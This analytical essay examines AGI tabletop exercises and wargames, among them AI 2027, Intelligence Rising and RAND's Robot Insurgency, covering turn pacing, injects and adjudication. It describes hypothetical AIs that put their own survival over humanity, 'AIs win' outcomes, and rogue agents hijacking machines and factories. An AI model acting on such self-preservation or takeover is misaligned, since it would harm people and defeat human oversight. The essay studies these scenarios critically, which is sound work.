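The AI Futures Project bases the pace of AI progress in its tabletop exercise on *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario it published in 2025. In the scenario, AI becomes better than the best human researchers at building AI, which leads to superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Steven Adler, an AI researcher who took part in one session, says AI abilities follow the pace of this forecast while about a dozen participants play presidents, companies and others with influence. Each 30-minute round covers a few months.

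Half an hour of the AI Futures exercise thus covers far less time than half an hour of Intelligence Rising, an eighth as much if "a few months" means three. But AI changes much more in each of those months, so a government may have to respond to a new kind of AI every round. In Intelligence Rising, it has years to respond to a new level.

Adler played the AI. He began by rolling dice to determine its values, because the designers believe nobody yet knows how to make an AI behave as intended. The roll gave him a character that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity. The AI became more capable every round, including at training still more powerful AI, with no roll to decide how fast it improved. Adler points out, though, that he could not actually plan like a superintelligence.

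The designers therefore treat the AI's values as uncertain but take its speed of development as given. This suits their question, which is how events might unfold if AI develops this fast. But their forecasts of speed are very uncertain too. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project published new estimates for the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who work closely together, gave medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030. Three months earlier, their medians had been late 2029 and early 2032. The exercise starts in April 2027 with a superhuman coder already built, earlier than either of them expected a similar milestone. Like Intelligence Rising, it runs faster than the median estimates of people who designed it.

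Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals Wargame* describes how the organisers adapted the AI 2027 exercise to explore the future of animal advocacy. They first ran the original unchanged to learn how it worked, then wrote their own starting scenario, which they call an amateur forecast, and ran four rounds in three hours. In *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a player remembers an AI Futures session that lasted more than six hours instead of the usual four, and felt that another game, which lasted an hour and a half, taught about as much. The player wished both games could respond accurately to creative strategies instead of relying on whatever the gamemaster had time to decide. A published forecast gives everyone the same timetable, but someone still has to improvise when players do something it doesn't cover.

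### Why China lost in the "Optimal China" run

The AI Futures Project also varies how competent and how worried about AI each government is. In a scenario similar to its "Plan A", the US government is more competent and more worried than the designers expect, and it leads an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The humans easily won one run of this scenario because the pause succeeded. In "Optimal China", the Chinese government has these qualities instead, and it regards both human extinction and American dominance through AI as unacceptable. The American government and companies behave roughly as the designers expect. The AIs easily won a run of this scenario.

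Play began about nine months before superintelligence. Each round covered a few months, so China had perhaps three or four rounds to change the outcome. That was not enough time to build chip factories, win over many other countries, or wait for an accident that might frighten Washington. But Kokotajlo thought the Chinese team could have been bolder, especially by pushing for a deal early, and wanted to play the scenario again.

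A player who took part in both scenarios put more weight on compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI. The United States had much more of it, and more international influence. If China refuses a pause proposed by the United States, the United States can still win the race by accepting some risk of an AI takeover, so China has good reason to accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. When China proposes the same pause, it has little to offer an American government that is ahead and isn't worried. In this run, China could not even win over Brazil, an economic partner that was afraid to oppose the United States.

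A longer game would have helped with only some of this. With three years instead of nine months, China could have worked on its compute gap, and an AI accident might have changed American minds. But if the United States had stayed ahead and unconcerned throughout, China would have been in the same weak position for longer. The late start kept China from improving its position, which was weak to begin with because of the compute gap.

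Comparing the two runs can't show how much each factor mattered, because the organisers changed both which country proposed the pause and whether the government with the most compute wanted one. Running the exercise with a Chinese team that has equal compute and nine months, and again with one that has the same compute disadvantage and three years, would test the two explanations better than either of these runs does.

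### How AI 2027 has compared with reality

*AI 2027* makes dated, numerical predictions, so it can be checked more rigorously than the technology tree in Intelligence Rising. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that quantitative measures of AI progress moved at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

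The figure depends on the averaging method. The authors graded 15 predictions and grouped them into categories. Averaging the categories gives 58% to 66%, but averaging the predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors prefer the lower range because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which they consider less informative than direct measures of what AI can do.

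Progress relative to the forecast varied a lot by measure. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether AI can fix real software problems, the forecast was 85% by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the forecast of $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace of a typical trajectory from the forecast's model, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve originally published, which contained an error.

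They also had trouble estimating "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up software research, and now think their estimate for early 2025 was too high. In a reply to a reader, they explain that they made it before METR published its study showing that developers worked more slowly with AI tools. Some of the apparent shortfall therefore comes from the high starting estimate rather than from slow progress.

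The grading affects how many rounds China would have had in the exercise. At 65% of the predicted pace, the nine months before superintelligence would become about 14. If each round covered three months, China would have had between four and five rounds instead of three. At 84% of the predicted pace, it would have had between three and four. Whether an extra round or two would have mattered depends on what China could do with them, but a government trying to negotiate a treaty would want them.

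Such a conversion assumes that AI progress would be slower by the same proportion throughout, which the authors themselves don't assume. The grading covers 2025, when people still did most AI research, so it doesn't test how fast progress would be in the period the exercise covers, when AI does much of that research. The authors calculate that at 65% of the predicted pace, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Adjusting for slower growth in compute and human labour, they get mid-2028 to mid-2030, or about two years for a step that takes one year in *AI 2027*.

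They have also kept changing how they measure progress. In April 2026, they called METR's time horizons the best single piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation, and faster growth on that measure was one reason they brought their forecasts forward. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, added methods based on uplift and revenue. It gives uplift the most weight, partly because it is clearer how much uplift an automated coder would produce, even though time horizons are easier to measure. These are sensible reasons to revise a forecast, but an exercise tied to *AI 2027* uses one fixed version of a view that has been revised several times.

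### How players can change the pace

Even in an exercise that follows a forecast, players can sometimes slow AI down or help a rival to catch up.

Compute is often the most important way for players to change the rate of progress. In about a third of the more recent games of Intelligence Rising that Gruetzemacher and colleagues review, China used military force to seize the factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the world's advanced chips. This set American companies back significantly, and in some games China restarted production for itself. In the "Optimal China" run, missile strikes destroyed data centres that held much of the world's compute. Taiwan then became more important, because its monthly production was larger relative to the compute that remained. For example, if Taiwan produces 2% of the world's existing compute every month and an attack destroys half of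 that compute, a month's production equals 4% of what is left.

Pauses can stop AI progress completely, but only if everyone observes them. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator may secretly ask each party to a treaty whether it will comply or cheat. Cheating is harder when players put effort into verification, but usually at least one team with substantial research resources still cheats. The humans in the Plan A run complied better.

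Theft can bring the second-place team's AI level with the leader's at once, though it doesn't improve the best AI. Theft of research secrets or AI models is among the most common events in Intelligence Rising, and a theft on the final turn can change the outcome of the race. The AI Futures exercise starts after one such theft has happened, so players can affect only later ones.

**Sabotage** lets a trailing team slow the leader. In quite a few games of Intelligence Rising, the runner-up attacked the leader to keep it from reaching transformative AI. For instance, China and Tencent might launch a cyber operation to halt Alphabet's research, or steal the system if they can.

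Players choose whether to use these levers, but someone else decides how much difference they make. A blockade of Taiwan might delay the next level by one turn or by three. In Intelligence Rising, such disruptions tend to slow AI without stopping it, partly because the games assumed that companies could also get chips from TSMC's new factory in Arizona by 2026 or 2027. Gruetzemacher and colleagues later noted that the factory might not be producing chips until 2028 and would have limited capacity, so losing Taiwan could be worse than their games suggested. A player who concluded that a blockade is survivable would have been relying on the earlier date, which nobody at the table had discussed.

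### One treaty under two clocks

An invented example shows how much can depend on turn length alone. Two governments want a treaty to stop either from building an AI capability that would let it dominate the other. The treaty takes three turns. They agree to talk in the first, work out how to inspect each other's data centres in the second, and sign and begin inspections in the third. The designers have set the capability to arrive 16 months after the start if there is no treaty.

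Two groups play this game and make the same decisions. The only difference is that the first has six-month turns and the second has three-month turns.

| | Six-month turns | Three-month turns |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty takes effect | End of turn three, month 18 | End of turn three, month 9 |
| Capability due without a treaty | Turn three, month 16 | Turn six, month 16 |
| Outcome | One side gets the capability before inspections begin | Inspections begin seven months before anyone could build it |
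| Lesson players are likely to draw | Diplomacy is too slow, so prepare to win the race | Diplomacy works if it starts early |

Both groups played equally well, and both games used the same AI forecast. By shortening the turns, the designers made diplomacy twice as fast, perhaps without realising they were making an assumption about diplomacy. In general, a treaty that takes *k* turns of *L* months each comes in time only if *k* × *L* is less than *D*, the number of months until the capability arrives. The designers choose *L* and *D*, and often *k*.

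They could also have moved the capability to turn six by keeping six-month turns and delaying the AI until month 34. The treaty would then take effect in month 18, again well before the capability. Players would probably draw the same lesson about diplomacy, but this time the treaty would have come first because AI progress was slower. The two games would look identical in an after-action report that gives only turn numbers.

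A treaty negotiated over three turns takes six years in Intelligence Rising and perhaps nine months in the AI Futures exercise. Before comparing the two games as evidence about cooperation, a reader has to convert their turns into months and ask how long such a treaty would really take.

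## How injects bring in assumptions during play

Scenario writers keep adding assumptions about AI after play begins. Players receive an inject as news, and in a crisis people ask how to respond before they ask whether the event could happen. The assumptions in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise are easy to identify because players receive only two blocks of information, an attack and an update a week later. Each block requires certain things to already be true about AI and the world's defences.

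### Turn one: an attack by an unknown attacker

The opening attack on vehicles, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and a fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks worldwide. Players have accepted that a single attacker can reach many kinds of machine at about the same time and make them kill people. They don't know who the attacker is, so they haven't yet accepted anything about AI.

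That is hard for any attacker to achieve, because a car, a warehouse robot and a water pump run different software from different companies. The attacker needs either a separate way into each or a weakness that they share, such as a common supplier of software updates. Smith and colleagues don't specify which in their summary of the scenario, but it matters for the response. Engineers can fix a shared weakness once, while separate weaknesses leave the government with hundreds of problems to solve.

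In all four runs, players asked which systems were most exposed and whether the government could shut them down on a large scale. They also asked whether more attacks were coming, and said that not knowing would push them to respond more aggressively. These questions were sensible, but none of them tested whether the first attack was plausible.

The exercise points to an AI attacker even while the attacker's identity seems open. In RAND's synopsis of the first turn, the government considers whether to shut down digital systems "to contain AI agents", a week before the story confirms that AI agents are involved. Players also have good reason to suspect an AI because they have been invited to a series of exercises on AGI.

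### Turn two: the AI did it

Players now learn that AI agents carried out the attack and are taking over factories. This also changes the meaning of what they accepted in turn one. They had agreed that someone, perhaps a government with thousands of skilled staff, could hijack robots and power systems across the world. Now they have to accept that AI can do this by itself.

| What must be true | Turn one | Turn two |
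|---|---|---|
| Skill | Someone can take over many kinds of machine | AI agents can do it without human direction, and can take over factories too |
| Reliability | Enough attacks work to kill 26 people | The agents keep operating for at least a week with nobody correcting their mistakes |
| Physical access | Attackers can reach vehicles, robots, power and water through networks | They can reach factories as well, and workers can't simply pull the plug |
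| Speed of spread | Similar attacks occur worldwide | The agents are in digital systems worldwide a week later |
| Weakness of defence | Nobody prevents the attack or can say who is behind it | Nobody has contained the agents, although investigators have identified them |

Several of these cells leave a further choice unstated. With the speed of spread, for example, the agents may have spread across the world in a week, or they may have spread unnoticed for months before the attack. A government worried about the first possibility would want to respond faster, while one worried about the second would want to search its networks now.

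It also matters where the agents run. An ordinary computer virus is small and can copy itself onto almost anything, but a capable AI model usually needs much more powerful hardware. The published scenario leaves out whether the agents are small enough for ordinary machines or run in a limited number of data centres and operate everything else remotely. In the second case, cutting off those data centres might stop most of the attack. Players did discuss isolating compromised data centres, but whether this would work depends on where the agents run, and so does much of the players' conclusion that an effective response might be nearly impossible.

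Reliability is the easiest assumption to overlook. Suppose that taking over a factory requires 20 steps and an agent gets each step right 95% of the time. It will complete all 20 on about 36% of its attempts (0.95^20). Many agents can keep trying, so they would still take over some factories. But they would fail nearly twice for every success, and each failure would give investigators something to study.

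Turn two assumes, in the defenders' favour, that the attacker has been identified. The players' advice in turn one had depended on who was behind the attack, and the update gives them a confirmed answer. In a real crisis, officials might still have three competing explanations after a week and have to choose a response anyway. Defence is weak almost everywhere in the scenario, but attribution succeeds, so players in turn two never had to act while unsure whether they faced an AI or a foreign government using one.

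### What never goes wrong

Writers can also make AI look stronger by leaving out its failures. RAND's published summary of Robot Insurgency mentions no failed attack, no group of agents halted by a power cut, and no company or country that fought them off. The full briefing may have included such failures. But if players hear only about the attacks that worked, they can't tell whether the agents succeed nine times in ten or once in a thousand.

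Players tend to fill such gaps themselves. In one run, they reasoned that agents like these would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the government would need another way to communicate. In all the runs, they thought critical infrastructure might be too badly compromised to recover easily. These inferences are reasonable, but they give the AI more reach than the synopsis does. If the briefing had mentioned one city whose water company had kept the agents out, players might have asked how it did so and whether others could copy it.

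The agents' silence has a similar effect. They have no known motive and don't communicate, so players asked for help understanding a rogue AI's psychology. If the AI had made a demand, or had been clumsily pursuing a task from its developer, the players would have had a different discussion, perhaps about bargaining or asking the developer for help.

The summary also includes no defensive AI. At least some players in every run argued that the country would need its own AI to defend against such attacks, and wanted a plan for developing it during the crisis. They took its absence as a fact about the country's preparations, but it could equally result from RAND setting the scenario in the near future, in a largely unchanged world.

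### Why players let assumptions pass

Very few of these assumptions are stated outright, where players could dispute them. For example, the statement that agents "are taking control of factories" presupposes that factories can be controlled from outside and that the agents know how to run them. Players would be likely to challenge these points if a briefing stated them separately, but will mostly let them pass when they are mentioned on the way to a question about what the President should do.

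The expert briefer makes an inject's assumptions harder to challenge, because a real subject-matter expert is describing an invented event. If a player asks whether the agents could have reached the banking system and the expert says yes, the player can't tell whether that is a fact about the story or a professional opinion about AI. The briefer should make the difference clear, and can easily do so by saying "in this scenario, yes" or "yes, and I think that's realistic".

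The order of the turns also makes the premise harder to question. When players review their first advice at the end, they already know that an AI was responsible. A player who doubted that an AI could do this has been told that it did in the story, but has been given no evidence that it could in reality.

People who run games often tell players not to "fight the scenario". Smith and colleagues describe no such rule for Robot Insurgency, but the roles still discourage players from disputing its assumptions. Someone playing the Secretary of Defense can ask how sure the intelligence agencies are that AI agents were responsible, because a real Secretary would. If the same player objects that no AI could run a factory, that interrupts the simulated Principals Committee meeting when perhaps 40 minutes remain.

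Organisers may also treat a player's objection as a failure of imagination. Players of Intelligence Rising often resisted scenarios in which one company becomes rich enough to control what happens next. Gruetzemacher and colleagues accept that this resistance may reflect a realistic view of markets, but they also suggest that players find extreme scenarios hard to imagine, and cite the East India Company as a precedent for such a company. Both explanations are plausible, and playing the game can't establish which is right.

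Sometimes the sceptical player is being rigid. Tetlock and Lebow (2017), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied how professional observers of world politics reason about history. Experts who were strongly committed to a general theory and preferred settled explanations were more likely to reject the idea that an outcome they had already explained had nearly gone another way. An AI expert with a firm theory of what AI can't do might dismiss a scenario for the same reason. Organisers therefore don't have to give in to every objection, but they should record each one in the after-action report, so that readers know if, for example, six cyber experts in four sessions said that nobody could hijack so many kinds of machine at once.

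### Do detailed scenarios make people believe them?

Hidden assumptions in an exercise can do harm outside it mainly by changing what players believe. There is some evidence that imagining a future makes it seem more likely, though most of it comes from settings unlike a tabletop exercise.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts over almost 20 years. He found that "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily, generally forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes a scenario exercise that Tetlock ran with some of the experts. Around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, they estimated the chance that Canada would break up. Their probabilities for the possible answers added up to 1.0, as they should. Tetlock then split the question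 into detailed scenarios that combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of acrimony, and asked for the probability of each.

The probabilities of the detailed scenarios added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among the foxes. They should have added up to no more than 1, since only one of the scenarios could happen. The foxes found each scenario plausible when they considered it separately, so they gave some probability to each.

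A common remedy is to scale the probabilities down until they add up to 100%, but this doesn't necessarily restore the original forecast. Suppose an expert first gives a break-up a 10% chance. After thinking through the scenarios, she gives a total of 60% to those that end in a break-up and 98% to the others. Scaling down turns the 60% into 60/158, or about 38%, nearly four times her first estimate. Something similar seems to have happened to Tetlock's foxes, whose accuracy after scaling fell to the level of the hedgehogs. According to Econlib (2006), an economics website, the exercise led people to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen, and the foxes who specialised in the topic were the most prone to this error.

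That is awkward for anyone who runs AGI exercises, because open-minded specialists are the people they want to invite. Robot Insurgency may not have the same effect, though. Tetlock's experts estimated probabilities for many branches, whereas RAND's players work through one story and, in the published procedure, give no probabilities. Turn one is closest to Tetlock's exercise because players consider China, terrorists and a rogue AI as possible culprits, but the scenario settles on one of them in turn two.

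An older experiment, reported in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), is closer to what happens in turn two. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine the result. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning were more likely to expect him to win, and the same was true for Gerald Ford. Earlier researchers had found that explaining a hypothetical event makes it seem more likely, because people invent causes for it. Carroll argued that making the event easier to picture might be enough. Players in a tabletop exercise picture the crisis for two hours and spend much of that time explaining how it came about.

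Sherman and colleagues found in 1985 that people who imagined having the symptoms of a disease gave themselves a higher chance of catching it than people who only read a description did. If this carries over to AI, playing through a crisis may change people's expectations more than reading the after-action report would.

Carroll's explanation relies on the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a successful 2016 replication of a classic task in which people judge whether certain letters appear more often in the first or the third position in a word. About 2,900 participants leaned towards the first position, where examples are easier to think of, by half a standard deviation. This supports the general mechanism, but judging letter positions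 is very different from judging the risk of rogue AI, and the result doesn't replicate Carroll's election experiment.

Together, these studies give reason to suspect that an exercise raises players' estimates of how likely the kind of crisis it depicts is. They can't show how large the effect is or whether it lasts. They also don't show that the new estimates are wrong, since someone who had never considered an AI-run cyberattack may have started with an estimate that was too low.

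### Impressions from Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report large changes in belief, but they describe these as facilitator impressions, formed while talking to players during and just after games. A separate study with surveys and interviews was still to come when they wrote.

The 43 games were not set up to measure players' beliefs. Facilitators had a form to fill in after each game, recording the story and how strongly each of 11 themes, such as espionage or military threats, had featured. They completed it for 17 games. Nothing in the description of the form suggests that it recorded what players had believed beforehand. The players were also unusual. At least 39 games included someone working or training in AI development or governance, and all five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism community, where concern about AI risk is common.

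Players reportedly changed their views in two ways. Some came to accept that transformative AI was possible. Players also tended to arrive with fairly confident views about how AI would progress and leave with more respect for the uncertainty. Only the first change brings players closer to the designers' premise, but a player could answer yes to "did the game change your mind?" because of either.

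The facilitators write that running the games also greatly increased their own concern about an AI race, especially about a direct military conflict. Their concern may be justified, but the games are a poor reason for it to grow, since the facilitators wrote the rules themselves.

Measuring belief properly would not be hard. Before the briefing, each player would privately write down the chance of, say, an AI-run cyberattack that kills people within five years, then answer again afterwards and a few months later. The first answer has to be on paper because people misremember their own predictions. Collins reports that many of Tetlock's experts later overstated the probabilities they had given to events that came true. A second group could read the scenario without playing it, which would separate the effect of the story from that of the role-play.

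### What a real incident can confirm

Real events test the assumptions better than players' reactions do, but a single event rarely tests them all. If AI agents break into a company's servers without being told to, that is good evidence for two of the assumptions in turn two, that AI can have the skill and that developers can lose control of it. It is weaker evidence about how reliably AI can do this, unless investigators also count failed attempts.

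The same break-in would show little about factories, robots or water systems, because computers that store data and code are easier to reach through a network than machinery that somebody has to restart by hand. It would not confirm the spread either, because agents that attack from their developer's data centre, where the developer can switch them off, are in a very different position from agents that run on other people's machines around the world. If the developer stops its agents within days, the incident counts against the assumption that nobody can contain them, at least for agents running in the developer's data centre.

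People who have just read about a real AI attack will probably find Robot Insurgency more believable as a whole. But the attack is a reason to raise their estimates only for the rows of the table that it resembles. If they raise the others too, they are treating evidence for the best-supported part of the scenario as evidence for parts that have hardly any.

### A crisis exercise needs a crisis

RAND has a good answer to much of this criticism. Players would learn little from a session in which the agents fail, the water company fixes its pumps and the Principals Committee adjourns. A fire drill also assumes a fire, and people don't see that as exaggerating the risk of one.

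Some findings depend on very few of the assumptions. Players looked for actions that would make sense whoever was responsible, and proposed strengthening cyber defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. The need for fast attribution emerged in turn one, when the attacker could have been entirely human. Both findings would largely hold even if AI turned out to be half as capable as the writers assumed.

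But this defence justifies only as severe a crisis as the discussion requires. Players could have debated how to cooperate with China against a rogue AI even if the agents had been loose in only one country's networks, or had broken into factories but mostly failed to run them. A worldwide spread with no reported setbacks made the meeting more dramatic, but it also explains the players' bleakest conclusion.

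### How to audit an inject

Designers can check an inject before play, and readers can do it afterwards with the published scenario. It takes a few steps:

1. Rewrite the inject as a list of separate claims, including everything that must be true for it to happen. The rows of the table above are a reasonable starting point.
2. Note where each claim came from: the script, the briefer's answers, the list of options or the players themselves.
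3. Look for the missing failures. For every success in the inject, ask how many attempts it took and what defenders learned from the ones that failed.
4. Weaken one claim at a time and ask whether the players' advice would change.
5. Print any claim that would change the advice next to the finding that depends on it.

The inject that gives the agents control of factories assumes that factories are reachable from outside, that the agents can operate them, and that staff can't cut the power or take over by hand. If a player thinks each of these is 80% likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If staff can cut the power, secure communications would still be worth having, because someone has to tell the factories to do it. But electromagnetic pulse weapons, which players raised as the most severe way to counterattack, would be much harder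 to justify.

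## How adjudicators decide the military effect of a capability

When a player orders an attack, the adjudicator decides whether it works. In an AGI exercise, that decision also determines how much military power a capable AI gives its owner. The adjudicator may have only a few minutes to decide and no record of similar attacks to consult.

### One order and three rulings

Suppose the American team orders its new AI to shut down an enemy's air-defence radars for two days so that American aircraft can get through. The adjudicator first clarifies the order, including which radars the team wants to attack and how the AI is supposed to reach them. The adjudicator then works out the possible outcomes, from no effect to a complete blackout, and picks one. Finally, the adjudicator decides what each side learns. The enemy may find out that its radars have failed but not that an AI was responsible.

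Under free adjudication, the umpire might consult a cyber expert, who thinks the AI could probably get into the newer radars but not the older ones. The umpire might then rule that half of the radars stop working for a day.

Under rigid adjudication, the umpire looks up the result in a table. For example, if the Americans have a cyber score of eight and the enemy has a defence score of five, the advantage of three means that the attack succeeds on a die roll of three or more. Everyone can see that the odds are two in three, but not why the designers chose them.

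In a matrix game, the American team has to argue its case, perhaps by pointing out that the AI has already found flaws in similar software. The enemy team might reply that its radars have no connection to outside networks. Jeff Appleget of the Naval Postgraduate School lists several ways to settle such an argument, including a vote, an umpire's decision and an average of people's probability estimates (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022, *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches*, the proceedings of a US Naval War College event). If three judges put the chance of success at 20%, 40% and 60%, the average is 40%, and a dice roll at those odds decides whether the action succeeds.

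The AI and the order are the same in all three games, but the Americans' prospects are quite different. An after-action report that records only "the AI attack on the radars succeeded" omits most of what a reader needs to know.

Military gamers have disagreed about these methods since the nineteenth century. According to *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* (Hanley, 2017), the Prussian army tried to write rigid rules for calculating the results of battles. As wargaming spread after Prussia's victories in 1866 and 1870, semi-rigid methods and the game director's judgement became more popular.

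### The evidence a ruling needs

Each method depends on a different kind of evidence, and all of them run short of it when the weapon is a superhuman AI.

| Method | Evidence it needs | Difficulty with superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Experts who have seen similar actions succeed and fail | Nobody has seen a superhuman AI used in a war |
| Rigid | Success rates from tests, exercises or combat | The tests would need both the AI and an enemy trying to stop it |
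| Matrix | Facts that players can cite for and against, and judges able to weigh them | The more persuasive speaker may win because nobody can check the claims |

Halsey Alfa, a Naval War College programme that repeatedly games a naval war in the Pacific, has good evidence for its rulings. Burns and colleagues report that its adjudication tables draw on real operations, exercises, weapons tests and intelligence assessments. They also draw on earlier Halsey games, so even these tables partly reflect previous rulings. For a superhuman AI, adjudicators might have only earlier games to draw on.

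The programme's Craig Koerner says that the results of missile strikes are relatively easy to work out, but that the effects of surveillance, measures to defeat it, and confusion at headquarters are much harder to judge. For example, if an overloaded staff overlooks a vulnerable unit, he says of the consequences that "we really don't know". A very capable AI could help a great deal in these areas by sorting intelligence and relieving overloaded staffs. Some of the most important effects in an AGI exercise are therefore among those that adjudicators understand least.

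Adjudicators can start from test results for existing AI, such as how often a model finds a certain kind of software flaw. They still have to guess how a much better model would perform against people who are trying to stop it.

### Are adjudicators really players?

Downes-Martin, then a professor at the US Naval War College, argued in *Adjudication* (2011) that the adjudicators become the dominant players in a game about a new kind of conflict.

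His argument starts with traditional battles, in which physics and records of many past fights limit what can happen. Adjudicators can roll dice within those limits, or pick the outcome that presents players with the problem the sponsor wants to study. But if the subject is an information war during a regional nuclear conflict, there are almost no past cases. Adjudicators then have to decide which outcomes are possible before choosing one, and they also control what each team finds out.

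Adjudicators do all this without knowing any more than the players about how such a war would work. Downes-Martin asks why, if their expert advisers do know more, those experts aren't playing. He concludes that adjudicators "decide the rules of the game dynamically from a position of ignorance". Adjudicators may still be confident in their rulings. He cites research in which the least competent people rated themselves well above average, and argues that experienced, successful people tend to overestimate their control over unfamiliar events. Organisers often choose such people as adjudicators.

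In the published article, also called *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2013) applies the argument to games that explore novel problems rather than games that teach officers about well-understood ones. The argument therefore applies to almost any AGI exercise meant to produce findings.

A Cold War game shows how a control team can make a decision that seems to belong to the players. Reid Pauly, a political scientist who studied archived games, told the forum at the Naval War College that senior American policymakers were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons in them. In one of the few exceptions, the team playing the Soviet Union had submitted a pre-emptive strike order as a contingency. Control launched the strike without letting the team give the final order. Another participant at the forum thought that control should have asked first, since drafting a contingent order is much easier than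 giving it. It is therefore unclear whether to count this game as one in which the players chose nuclear war.

Downes-Martin proposes two remedies. One is to analyse the adjudicators in the same way as the players. A note-taker would record each ruling, the alternatives the adjudicators considered and why they rejected them. The other is to study what players believe and how they read each other's actions, rather than what they decide. A nuclear game at the college in 2009 did this by comparing the message each team meant to send with the one its opponent received.

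The first remedy is easy to apply and follows directly from his argument. The second depends on his hypothesis that people's beliefs are stable enough to carry over from a game to a real crisis. This is doubtful for AGI exercises, because the facilitators of Intelligence Rising report that playing can change beliefs a great deal.

### The defence of expert umpires

Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication in the college's war gaming department, disagrees that the people in the white cell are players. He argues that experts apply rules they carry in their heads, based on experience. He also admits that this experience can be thin, and doubts that anyone could tell him how to repel 20 bombers from the sea. His main defence is that a ruling only has to be plausible enough for players to make their next decision, even if it doesn't predict reality, because the game is run to see those decisions.

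Jeremy Sepinsky, a wargame designer at the American research organisation CNA, thinks debate between experts is especially useful for future technology, because nobody knows the numbers that a detailed model would require. Debate also lets everyone hear the reasons for a ruling. He argues that even a perfect model of the weapons wouldn't make the story of the game much more accurate, because players can't predict what they would decide in a real war. He sees this as a reason not to worry too much about the accuracy of the rulings. Downes-Martin makes the same point about players but takes it as a reason to distrust the game's results.

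Sepinsky also says that having more experts, and more knowledgeable ones, should increase confidence in a ruling. That is true if the experts have different kinds of relevant experience, but ten people who have all read the same AI forecasts may agree and still be wrong.

Will Startin's answer is the most useful in practice. He designs games for the Navy Warfare Development Command and accepts that the white cell is a player, so a lead adjudicator reviews his team's rulings, and the team tells players which assumptions and sources it used. But Startin's adjudicators have two weeks for each move because the players email their orders. The facilitator of an AGI exercise may have to rule before the next half-hour round begins.

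These are good reasons for using expert umpires to study how officials respond when their radars suddenly fail, but an umpire's ruling on whether an AI could make the radars fail is only an opinion.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute about adjudication concerns Millennium Challenge, an experiment that U.S. Joint Forces Command ran in the summer of 2002 to assess new ways of fighting. It combined live and simulated forces, and more than 13,500 personnel took part from 25 locations.

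Early on, the opposing force defeated a simulated US Navy battle group in ten minutes. It attacked from commercial ships and used other unconventional methods, according to the National Security Archive (2024). The organisers put the lost ships back into play and continued.

They also restricted what the opposing force could do. It had to switch on its anti-aircraft radars so that American forces could destroy them, and it couldn't shoot at the aircraft bringing in American troops. Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine general who led the opposing force, said officials also made him reveal where some of his units were. *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), an internal report from that August, discusses limits on the opposing force's freedom that could affect how people judged the new concepts. It describes its own evaluations as subjective, but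 the command's report on the experiment acknowledged that the constraints had grown until "the end state was scripted" and an American victory was certain.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test* quotes Lieutenant General William Hobbins, who headed the air and space component. He credited the stealth of the B-2 bomber and the F/A-22 fighter, which was not yet in service, with getting inside the enemy's air defences and opening the way for other forces. Stealth may well have deserved some credit, but the enemy had been ordered to expose its radars, so we can't tell from the exercise how much.

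According to the encyclopedia article *Millennium Challenge 2002*, the command's spokesman nevertheless said that the exercise had properly validated all the major concepts. He said that recommendations, including some on procurement, would go to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Anderson and Dilegge (2015) write in *Six Rules for Wargaming* that teachers of wargaming have used Millennium Challenge for over a decade as an example of how not to run a game. Anderson was on the opposing team, so he is hardly neutral, but the command's admission supports him on the main point.

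Putting the ships back was reasonable, since thousands of people had come to practise the later stages of a campaign. But the organisers were wrong to present the scripted stages as a test. The early defeat does not prove what would happen in a real war, because it depended on how the simulation handled the attack. It was most useful as a warning that the Navy should study such attacks by other means.

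### The games before Midway

A similar story about the Japanese navy is less certain. In May 1942, its officers rehearsed their attack on Midway. The dice gave American bombers nine hits, which sank two Japanese aircraft carriers. Matome Ugaki, the admiral in charge, is said to have reduced the nine hits to three, which saved one carrier, and later allowed the other back into play. Japan lost four carriers in the real battle.

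The story of Ugaki's ruling comes mainly from a post-war book by two Japanese naval officers, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, and historians have found Fuchida unreliable on other parts of the battle. Even if the story is accurate, the ruling may have been closer to reality than the dice result was. The bombers in the game flew from land, and in the real battle no land-based aircraft hit a Japanese carrier. American carrier aircraft sank all four Japanese carriers.

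He may have been right about the bombers and still made poor use of the game. After the dice roll, the officers could have discussed what Japan would do if it lost carriers, whatever they thought of the odds. Similarly, an umpire in an AGI exercise who considers an AI attack implausible can rule that it fails and then spend ten minutes on what would have happened if it had succeeded.

### Rulings and safety rolls in Intelligence Rising

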